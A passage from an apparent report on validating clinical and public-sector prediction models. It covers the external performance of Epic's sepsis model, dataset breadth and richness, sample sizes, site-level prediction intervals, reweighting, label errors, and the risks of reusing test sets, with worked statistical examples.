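Some of the drop therefore has nothing to do with the move to a new hospital. But this does little to defend version 1, because a prediction is of little use once doctors have started treatment. When researchers in a 2024 study at Michigan counted only scores from before treatment, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

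*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Of these patients, 87% came from one network of nine hospitals and the rest from the University of Michigan, so the sample was less varied than one might expect from its size. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the network's hospitals, and even the highest was below Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

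The 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure was 0.61 to 0.70, but this describes the average across hospitals. A hospital considering the model also needs to know how much performance varies between hospitals. A rough calculation from the eleven results that Patel and colleagues pooled gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 0.8 for the next hospital, which extends from guessing to the performance Epic reported.

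### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems that had refitted it. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

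| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time the developer's AUROC, 0.83 to 0.86, held up well. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, did worse in every system. Even so, at least about three-quarters of the encounters that version 2 flagged did not involve sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

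Michigan had a lower positive predictive value than MetroHealth because many more patients without sepsis crossed the threshold there. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth and more than twice as common at Michigan, so frequency alone would have given MetroHealth the lowest value. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan's positive predictive value would have been about 39%.

Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at detecting infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, while at Michigan and Oregon less than half did. The Michigan and Oregon data also came only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

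Laboratory routines also affected the results. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. If those patients were counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

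The definition of sepsis could bias the results in the model's favour. Patients counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted staff to do both could later count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect unlikely, but the hospitals were already using version 1's alerts.

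Even with the same patients and the same model, changing the definition of sepsis changes the result. When Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to 198,494 encounters, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Scoring by patient or by prediction

Version 2 calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for ten days gets 960 scores. Most of the figures above count each stay once. A patient might trigger an alert on Monday and develop sepsis on Friday. If researchers evaluate the model by patient, this can count as a success because the alert came before the sepsis. If they evaluate it by prediction, they judge each score separately, and the Monday alert counts as a false alarm unless sepsis follows within a set period, such as eight hours.

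In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where version 2 had not been refitted.

| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The researchers give several reasons why scoring by patient makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay, but half of these patients left within five hours, so there was little time for a false alert.

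Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after each one to avoid overwhelming staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alert could mute later alerts just before sepsis began.

Other studies found a smaller gap between the two methods. In Wong and colleagues' four systems, AUROC by prediction was 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 by prediction for sepsis within eight hours, compared with 0.89 by patient. Both studies used refitted models, which may have helped. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This test is harder because the model gets no credit for giving higher scores soon after admission, when most sepsis begins.

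The better method depends on what staff do with the alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, scoring by patient is reasonable. If every alert interrupts a nurse, scoring by prediction is closer to what the nurse will experience. A buyer comparing two vendors needs both to use the same method.

### Smaller losses in radiology

Medical imaging models seem to lose less performance in new places, at least by AUROC. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies that tested CT or MRI models internally and externally. The median drop in AUROC from internal to external testing was about 0.03.

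Error rates at a fixed threshold could change much more. One model for detecting neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% internally and 86% externally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested it on older trauma patients. If 5% of scans showed a fracture, the model's positive predictive value would fall from 43% to 13%. In two other studies, specificity rose and sensitivity fell, which can happen when scores at the new site are generally lower but the threshold stays the same.

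Six studies are too few to establish a typical drop in performance. An earlier, larger review cited by Suleman and colleagues was less encouraging. Of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% did worse on external data, and the AUROC of nearly a quarter fell by at least 0.10.

### Can one validation cover every site?

Some researchers want a central body to do most of the testing. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) doubt that thousands of health care organisations should each repeat the same evaluation, and argue that much of it could be "done once authoritatively". They compare this to medical licensing, where hospitals rely on state agencies instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposes shared laboratories to evaluate models for the whole country.

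Version 1 of the Epic model is a good argument for central testing. A test at ten varied hospitals would probably have exposed its weaknesses before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A central body can also gather more cases than any one hospital and require competing vendors to use the same definitions and scoring methods. If a model performs consistently well at every test site, it seems wasteful for the next hospital to evaluate it from scratch.

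Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They accept that good, consistent results from dozens of places would be reassuring, but they still recommend a local study before any hospital uses a model. Existing external tests are also often weak. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a review of 78 such studies, of which 68% did not report checking calibration and 46% had fewer than 100 cases with the outcome.

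In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. External data also cannot show how a particular hospital's staff will respond to the output. Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital first test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", scoring current patients without showing staff the results. The hospital would compare the scores with what happened to the patients, refit the model if necessary, and repeat the test regularly.

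The sepsis results strongly support testing thresholds locally. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as 37 at Emory, so a national certificate with a single recommended threshold would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. The comparison with medical licensing is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor who moves to a hospital with sicker patients can notice the difference and adjust, while a model applies the same weights until someone refits it.

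External validation is still worthwhile. A hospital that relies only on local tests may discover that a model is poor after paying for it, and cannot tell whether a disappointing result comes from the model or from its own records. Testing at many external sites is a reasonably good way to settle both questions, and it shows how much performance varies.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nigam Shah co-wrote both the article calling for local validation and the proposal for national laboratories. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group that has been setting up such laboratories, says in *Building Trust in Health AI* that they would complement local validation. The two sides still disagree about how much of the work hospitals can share, which matters most to hospitals that cannot afford to do it alone.

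### What each approach costs small institutions

Palmieri and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they think many smaller hospitals may be unable to afford an independent audit. Among US hospitals that use AI or predictive models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Larger hospitals may not be ready either. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, says that hospitals need to validate AI where they use it, but that he does not know of a single US health system that can do this.

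Money would solve only part of the problem, because small hospitals also have few cases. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study together had 11,215 encounters and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about 11 months to see 100 cases, a common minimum for external validation. Epic advises refitting version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters, which would take each hospital nearly three years to collect.

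Central certification would cost a small hospital less, but the hospital might get less useful information. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes a meeting where participants could not agree who should pay. If vendors paid, they might expect approval in return and would probably pass the cost on to buyers. Participants also worried that tests run by large health systems would not reflect rural patients. The first service CHAI certified uses data from medical schools in New York and Atlanta, and Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the service cannot provide local validation.

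A small hospital could still learn a lot from a few weeks in silent mode. It could count the alerts without waiting for outcomes and decide whether staff could cope with them. If it then reviewed the records of 100 flagged patients and found that 15 had the disease, it would know its positive predictive value to within about seven percentage points. The review would not show how many cases the model missed, and the hospital would need to pool its results with those of similar hospitals to find out.

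## What makes a validation dataset rich and broad

A validation dataset is broad if it covers the places, periods, groups and conditions in which people will use the model. It is rich if it records a lot about each case, including a reliable outcome and the groups the person belongs to. Suppose a bank has ten million loans from one region, all made in good years, with no record of who was self-employed. Despite its size, this dataset is too narrow to show how a model would perform in other regions or in a recession, and it records too little about each borrower to show whether the model works for the self-employed.

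### Why more cases are not enough

Suppose a model's sensitivity averages 80% across hospitals but varies between them, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. A regulator wants to estimate the average from patients who have the disease. The 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(τ² / k + p(1 − p) / n)

Here τ is the standard deviation between hospitals, *k* is the number of hospitals, *p* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of patients.

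| Patients with the disease | Hospitals | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 16 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 16 points |
| 500 | 20 | 5 points |

If a validation dataset has 500 patients from one hospital, expanding it to 5,000 patients from the same hospital barely reduces the margin of error, because the extra patients only make the estimate for that hospital more precise. Spreading the original 500 patients over 20 hospitals cuts the margin by more than two-thirds.

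Extra cases do not make up for missing information. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people. Others used a survey of 1,382 people, which asked whether they intended to have children. The best survey model had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the best register model.

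Part of that gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample. When the researchers removed this difference, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, too close to the register model's 0.59 to show which was better. But when both models made predictions for the same people, the register model had larger errors. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions had scored 0.64 on the original survey data, and the registers contained no equivalent information.

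The registers did give a more precise F1 score, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.589 to 0.593 from a million test cases, compared with 0.68 to 0.83 from the survey's 395. The contest was mainly about the data used to build models, but the same limit applies to the data used to test them. A regulator can't check whether a model fails disabled people if nobody recorded which claimants have a disability, however many claims the dataset holds.

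### How many cases a test needs

A large dataset can still contain too few people who have the outcome. Only they provide information about sensitivity, so the margin of error depends on how many of them there are. The table assumes a sensitivity of 80% and ignores differences between sites.

| Positive cases | Margin of error | Total cases if 2% are positive | Total cases if the group is a tenth of the population |
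|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The last column shows how large a random sample of the whole population must be to contain that many positive cases from one group. Comparing two groups takes even more cases. If a model catches 85% of cases in one group and 70% in another, and the dataset has 50 positive cases from each, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the regulator could not rule out that the model works equally well for both.

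The 2026 paper *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calculates, for each group size, how extreme the decisions about a small group must be before a test can detect bias. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of all applicants. In a group of five, three or more refusals would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so even a refusal rate of 60% would not meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. In a group of 100, a refusal rate of 28% would meet it.

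Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 positive cases and ideally 200 or more. That can be too few for checking calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the share who actually deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

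Riley and colleagues calculate that 347 patients would be enough to measure this model's AUROC precisely, but that measuring its calibration precisely requires 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Increasing the sample to 2,137 would make the calibration results only slightly more stable, which might not justify the cost. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) points out that researchers can also set such targets for each minority group.

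### Averages that hide bad sites

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 patients from one large hospital, where a model is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 from nine small hospitals, where it is right 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 88% for a typical patient, with all patients weighted equally, but 72% for a typical hospital, with all ten hospitals weighted equally. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) gives each of 20 new hospitals equal weight. A supervisor should also ask for each site's result and number of cases.

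An average across sites can look excellent even when the individual results are poor. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins, which researchers tested on 10,014 patients in 12 studies. On average, it predicted 102 clots for every 100 that patients had. For a new population, however, the 95% range was 38 to 272, so the model might predict far too few clots or nearly three times as many as patients had.

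This range is a prediction interval, like the earlier one for the next hospital to use version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. The usual formula is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average, τ is again the standard deviation between sites, and *t* is about 2 when there are many sites. Adding sites reduces SE but not τ. In the example with an average sensitivity of 80%, the interval would still run from about 64% to 96% after a test at every hospital in the world.

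*Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter when choosing between models. The Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), which some national guidelines still recommend for suspected ovarian cancer, was developed on data from 143 patients at a single hospital, while ADNEX was developed on data from 5,909 patients. The study combined results for both models from 26 centres.

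| | RMI | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.82 to 0.99 |

The prediction interval shows that RMI's performance at a hospital could fall well below the reasonably good level that the confidence interval alone suggests. Barreñada and colleagues also estimate a 96% chance that ADNEX would be useful for referral decisions at a new centre, compared with 15% for RMI. These percentages are probably less certain than they look, because three of the researchers belong to the group that developed ADNEX and most of the studies they combined had a high risk of bias.

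### Leaving out one site at a time

Developers with data from several sites can estimate how a model will perform at a new one by using leave-one-site-out testing:

1. Set aside every case from one site.
2. Fit the model on the other sites, including all choices of variables and settings.
3. Test it on the site that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each site and report every result.

Unlike a random split, this prevents a model from benefiting from patterns found only at the test site, such as the hospital marks in the earlier X-ray example. For this reason, *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) uses the method on brain scans from 19 sites.

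*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three centres and 200 patients at each. With the centres mixed together, the model is 93% accurate. When each centre is left out in turn, accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61%. Pooling these results gives about 77%, which hides how badly the model did at the third centre. According to the guide, three centres also cannot show how the model would perform at a fourth.

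Leave-one-site-out testing produces a slightly different model in each round, so it evaluates the method used to build the models. That suits a developer, but a regulator usually receives a finished product and cannot refit it. The regulator can instead test the product at several sites that contributed nothing to its training and report the results for each site separately.

### Ovarian ultrasound in 20 centres

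The most convincing example of a broad dataset comes from ovarian cancer. Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, collected 17,119 images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The images came from 21 ultrasound systems made by nine manufacturers. For each of 19 centres, the researchers trained a neural network on data from the other centres and tested it on the one they had left out. (The twentieth had too few patients to serve as a test.)

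They compared the networks with 66 doctors, half of them experts, who judged the same images but never cases from their own centres.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| Experts | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| Non-experts | 78.7% | 77.3% |

The networks had a higher F1 score than each of the 66 doctors on the cases that doctor had judged. They also did better than both groups of doctors at every centre except Monza and Cagliari, and their probabilities matched the observed frequencies well. A single average could not have shown this consistency. A model scored higher when the researchers trained it on data from the centre where they tested it, which suggests that a conventional split would have overstated its performance.

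The dataset was also rich. Surgery had confirmed whether each tumour in the main test was malignant, and the records included the type of tumour, the patient's age, the ultrasound system and the year. The researchers could therefore look for weaknesses in each category. Training the networks to recognise ten tumour types instead of only "benign" and "malignant" also raised the F1 score from 82.2% to 83.5%.

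Such datasets are rare in this field. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 71 AI studies of gynaecological tumours, 90% of which used fewer than 1,000 cases. Christiansen and colleagues describe an earlier ultrasound model that its researchers compared with doctors at a single outside centre. The model caught 40% of cancers there, while the doctors caught 56% on average.

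Although the study covered 20 centres, all were referral centres, and 92% of the images came from machines made by GE. The doctors saw only the images, whereas in a clinic they would also know the patient's history. The study is strong evidence that the networks can work at other referral centres, but weaker evidence that they can work at a local clinic with different equipment and less experienced staff.

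### Rare cases and realistic proportions

A random sample of 1,000 patients will contain only about ten with a condition that affects 1% of patients. Researchers can include more of these patients on purpose. Christiansen and colleagues asked each centre for at least 50 consecutive malignant tumours and at least 50 benign ones examined just before or after them. As a result, 41% of the tumours in the main test were malignant.

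Rare types of a disease need separate results too. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, describe a model that distinguishes three heart rhythm disorders. Its F1 score is 0.80 when all patients are pooled, but 0.72 when each disorder counts equally, because the model does worse on the less common ones.

Adding rare cases changes the proportions in the dataset, so some results no longer apply directly to ordinary practice. In the ultrasound test, about 82% of the tumours that the networks classified as malignant were malignant (the positive predictive value). Van Calster and colleagues describe another ovarian study, in which 26% of tumours were malignant at cancer centres and 10% at other centres. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the networks' positive predictive value would be about 70% at the cancer centres and 43% at the others.

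Weighting corrects the proportions. Each case counts according to the formula

weight = share of its group in the target population / share of its group in the dataset

To match a clinic where 10% of tumours are malignant, a regulator would weight each malignant case in the ultrasound test by about 0.25 and each benign case by about 1.5.

Large weights make the results less precise. If people over 75 make up half of a model's future users but only 100 of the 1,000 cases in a dataset, each of those 100 cases has to count five times, and the weighted result is only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted cases. Weighting also assumes that the older people in the dataset resemble the older people who will use the model, and it cannot help if the dataset contains no one over 75.

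### How similar is each patient to the training data?

Simple weights use a few known characteristics, such as age, but patients can differ in many ways at once. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that measures how similar each new patient is to the patients used to build a model.

The researchers use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it on the original patients, so it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly. A larger reconstruction error means a new patient is more unusual. The researchers can then divide the new patients into similar and dissimilar groups and test the model being validated on each.

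The next step depends on where the model will be used. If it will stay at the original hospitals, the researchers weight the outside patients to match the original population and check whether the model does as well as it did in internal validation. If it will move to the new hospital, they keep that hospital's patients in their actual proportions, because the model will make predictions for the unusual ones too.

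The researchers tried this on 10,693 patients who had received replacement heart valves at five Dutch hospitals. They left out one hospital at a time and predicted which of its patients would die within 30 days. At four of the five hospitals, the model had larger errors than in internal validation. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them, which suggests it came from differences in their patients. At the other, much of the gap remained, so the model may have been less reliable than it appeared in internal validation.

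Errors were also markedly larger for dissimilar patients at every hospital. However, the researchers measured error with the Brier score, which rises when deaths are more common. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.03 on patients who all have a 3% risk of death and 0.09 on patients who all have a 10% risk. If the dissimilar patients were also sicker, part of the difference would come from their higher risk of death rather than from worse predictions.

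There is also no natural boundary between "similar" and "dissimilar", and matching fails if the new hospital has too few patients like the original ones. Still, the method could help a supervisor decide whether a disappointing result should lead to a better model or to limits on which patients the model may assess.

### When rich data show that an outcome is hard to predict

Sometimes a rich dataset shows that no available model predicts the outcome well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, researchers used detailed information from children's birth to age nine to try to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part, and the outcomes included eviction and a parent's loss of a job. No team made very accurate predictions,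 and the best did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

Six outcomes are few, and others might have been easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore used the same long-running survey to predict 484 outcomes, including school grades, health and family income. They had over 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured performance with *R*²:

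R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The median score was 0.03, so the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than the error from predicting the average. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight and whether the child's parents were married to each other.

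The researchers also compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single variable. The median improvement in *R*² was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. A supervisor can easily make the same comparison to check whether an agency is paying for a complicated model that predicts little better than a simple one.

These results come from an analysis of 2,121 families in one survey, with predictions made six years ahead. Models in public agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead and are trained on data from many more people, which could make them more accurate. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, and newer ones might do better. But agencies often have less information about each person, and their models must predict outcomes in a later period than their training data covers.

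Better data may not remove much of the remaining error. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out why their lives were so hard to predict. Drawing on that work, Cantrell and colleagues suggest that over a longer period, small differences between people have more time to grow and important events are more likely to intervene. In the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that even an ideal model would have an F1 score of only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data. The best model scored 0.76, so chance of this kind explains only part of the shortfall.

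A model with a low *R*² can still be useful for some purposes. Suppose 10% of families will be evicted, and a model identifies a tenth of all families as having a 20% risk. Its *R*² is only about 0.01, yet offering advice to those families would reach twice as many who will be evicted as offering it to the same number chosen at random. But 80% of the families it identifies will not be evicted, so the model would be a poor basis for refusing them a tenancy.

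### Wrong labels, privacy, cost and missing people

A large dataset is of little use if its recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose 500 of 25,000 patients have a disease, and the records wrongly list 1% of the healthy patients as having it. That adds 245 false cases. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 400 of the real cases and about 25 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 425 out of 745, or 57%. More data of the same quality would narrow the margin of error around 57% without bringing the estimate closer to 80%. A supervisor can estimate such errors by having independent experts recheck a random sample of both positive and negative records.

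Requiring the most reliable labels can make a dataset narrower. Christiansen and colleagues relied on surgery for accurate diagnoses, but this excluded women whose doctors chose to monitor a tumour instead. The researchers tested the network separately on 233 of these women, taking years of follow-up or the tumour's disappearance as evidence that it was benign. It correctly classified 92.7% of them, though all came from one centre in Stockholm. Accepting a somewhat weaker label for some patients seems better than leaving them out.

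Rich datasets raise a serious privacy problem, because the details that let a supervisor check small groups also make people easier to identify. Bakir and colleagues note that anonymising and managing medical data takes a lot of work. The Dutch contest partly solved the problem by having participants use the registers inside a secure computing environment, from which they could not export information about individuals. However, only 12 selected teams took part in that phase, compared with 41 in the survey phase. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method is another partial solution, because a hospital can share the trained autoencoder without sharing its patients' records.

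A supervisor may not need to collect and check 250,000 cases. If it can identify members of the smaller group in advance, it can sample 25,000 of them directly. If outcomes are already on record, it can select 500 positive cases and a similar number of negative ones, check their labels carefully, and weight the cases to restore the real proportions.

Unlabelled cases, whose outcomes are unknown, can also help. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that estimates how models' scores relate to outcomes, then applies that relationship to unlabelled cases. In a test on hospital records, it reduced the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using labelled cases alone. However, it appears to apply the same relationship to every group, so it could miss a group where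 the relationship differs, which is often what a supervisor most wants to find.

A dataset can cover hundreds of sites and still omit the people a model will affect. Suppose a benefits agency tests a fraud model on claims from all 300 of its offices, but only on claims made online. The dataset would leave out people who apply on paper, many of whom may be old or poor. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on AI-generated survey answers, lists groups that training data tend to cover poorly, including older people, people on low incomes, speakers of less common languages and people who rarely go online. It recommends deciding before testing which groups to check, based on the decision at stake, and reporting the result for the worst-served group.

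When groups are small, the worst result can be low by chance. If a model truly catches 80% of cases in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 positive cases, the lowest measured sensitivity will typically be just under 70%. A supervisor should therefore collect more cases from the group that did worst before concluding that the model fails it. There is no result to check for the paper applicants, so the agency would have to collect and test a sample of their claims, or stop using the model for these applicants.

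## What repeated testing adds and when it misleads

Good validation data are expensive, so supervisors will want to reuse them. Whether another test adds evidence depends on what changes between tests: the cases, the model or the analysts.

### New cases, old cases and new analysts

Suppose a worthless model passes a test 5% of the time by luck, while a good model passes 90% of the time. If a supervisor runs the test on three separate sets of new cases, the worthless model will pass all three only about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³), and the good model 73% of the time. Repeated testing adds this much evidence only if the sets don't share a flaw. If all three contain the same wrong labels, a model could pass each time for the same bad reason.

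Reusing old cases is different. Rerunning a fixed model on them gives the same score, and trying more models on them gives luck more chances. If each of 20 worthless models has a 5% chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a vendor tests 20 versions of a model and shows only the one that passed, that pass is little evidence that the model works. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. For an error rate of 5% and 20 attempts, the test must be strict enough that a worthless model has only a 0.25% chance of passing. The chance that any of 20 worthless models passes is then about 5%. To apply the correction, the supervisor has to know how many versions the vendor tested, including any the vendor didn't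 mention.

New analysts working on the same cases can catch the first team's mistakes, as Kapoor and Narayanan did when they found leakage in four studies of civil war. They can also show that a result does not depend on one team's choice of method. When 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge all failed to make very accurate predictions, poor technique was an unlikely explanation. But anything unusual about the data affects every team's results. If the 500 patients in a dataset happened to be easy to diagnose, ten teams would all overestimate the model's accuracy.

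### How reuse spoils a test set

The Bonferroni correction works when developers fix the list of models before testing. But they usually look at a score, change the model and test again. This process can fit the model to peculiarities of the test cases, which is called adaptive overfitting. It can happen even if the developers never see the cases.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how easily this can happen to a careful analyst. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. They used half the cases for training and held out the other half. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training cases, then kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out cases.

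About 500 of the 10,000 variables would pass both checks by luck, even though the double-checking looks sensible. A model that combined 500 of them was right on 63% of the held-out cases but only 50% of fresh ones. A typical variable would point to the right label in about 50.6% of the held-out cases, but combining 500 such small advantages raises the model's accuracy on those cases.

The researchers' solution is a reusable holdout. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the held-out cases:

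1. The analyst builds a model on the training cases and asks how accurate it is.
2. The algorithm calculates its accuracy on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the algorithm returns the training figure. (It varies the threshold slightly at random.) The analyst learns only that the figures roughly agree.
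4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out figure with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering, and the analyst needs new held-out cases.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out case, so the analyst cannot learn enough about those cases to fit a model to them. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers linked 20 of the variables to the label, the analyst still found a good model. The main drawback is lower precision, since a reported figure can be off by as much as the threshold.

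The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. By the proof's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would take about 69 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out cases, but the guarantee did not cover it.

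A supervisor can get some of the same protection by telling developers only whether they passed or failed. Ten such results can form at most 1,024 sequences, so they can make a false pass on the next test at most 1,024 times as likely. The supervisor could offset even this worst case with a stricter pass mark and a test set about six times as large.

### Reuse has usually done little harm

Researchers who checked heavily used test sets for the damage that is possible in theory have mostly found little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that developers had been testing on for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested old and new models on the new images.

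Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recent models lost less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If reusing the old images had caused the drops, recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most chances to adapt to those images.

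Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores. This suggests that reusing the test set explains little of the drop in accuracy. The result still isn't reassuring for a regulator, because small differences in how people selected the images moved accuracy by more than ten points, even though the researchers were trying to reproduce the original test.

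A larger study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoids this complication. It uses contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner. The study compared the two parts in 120 contests. When top entries showed signs of overfitting, the effect on accuracy was typically under one percentage point. In one contest with 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores still agreed closely.

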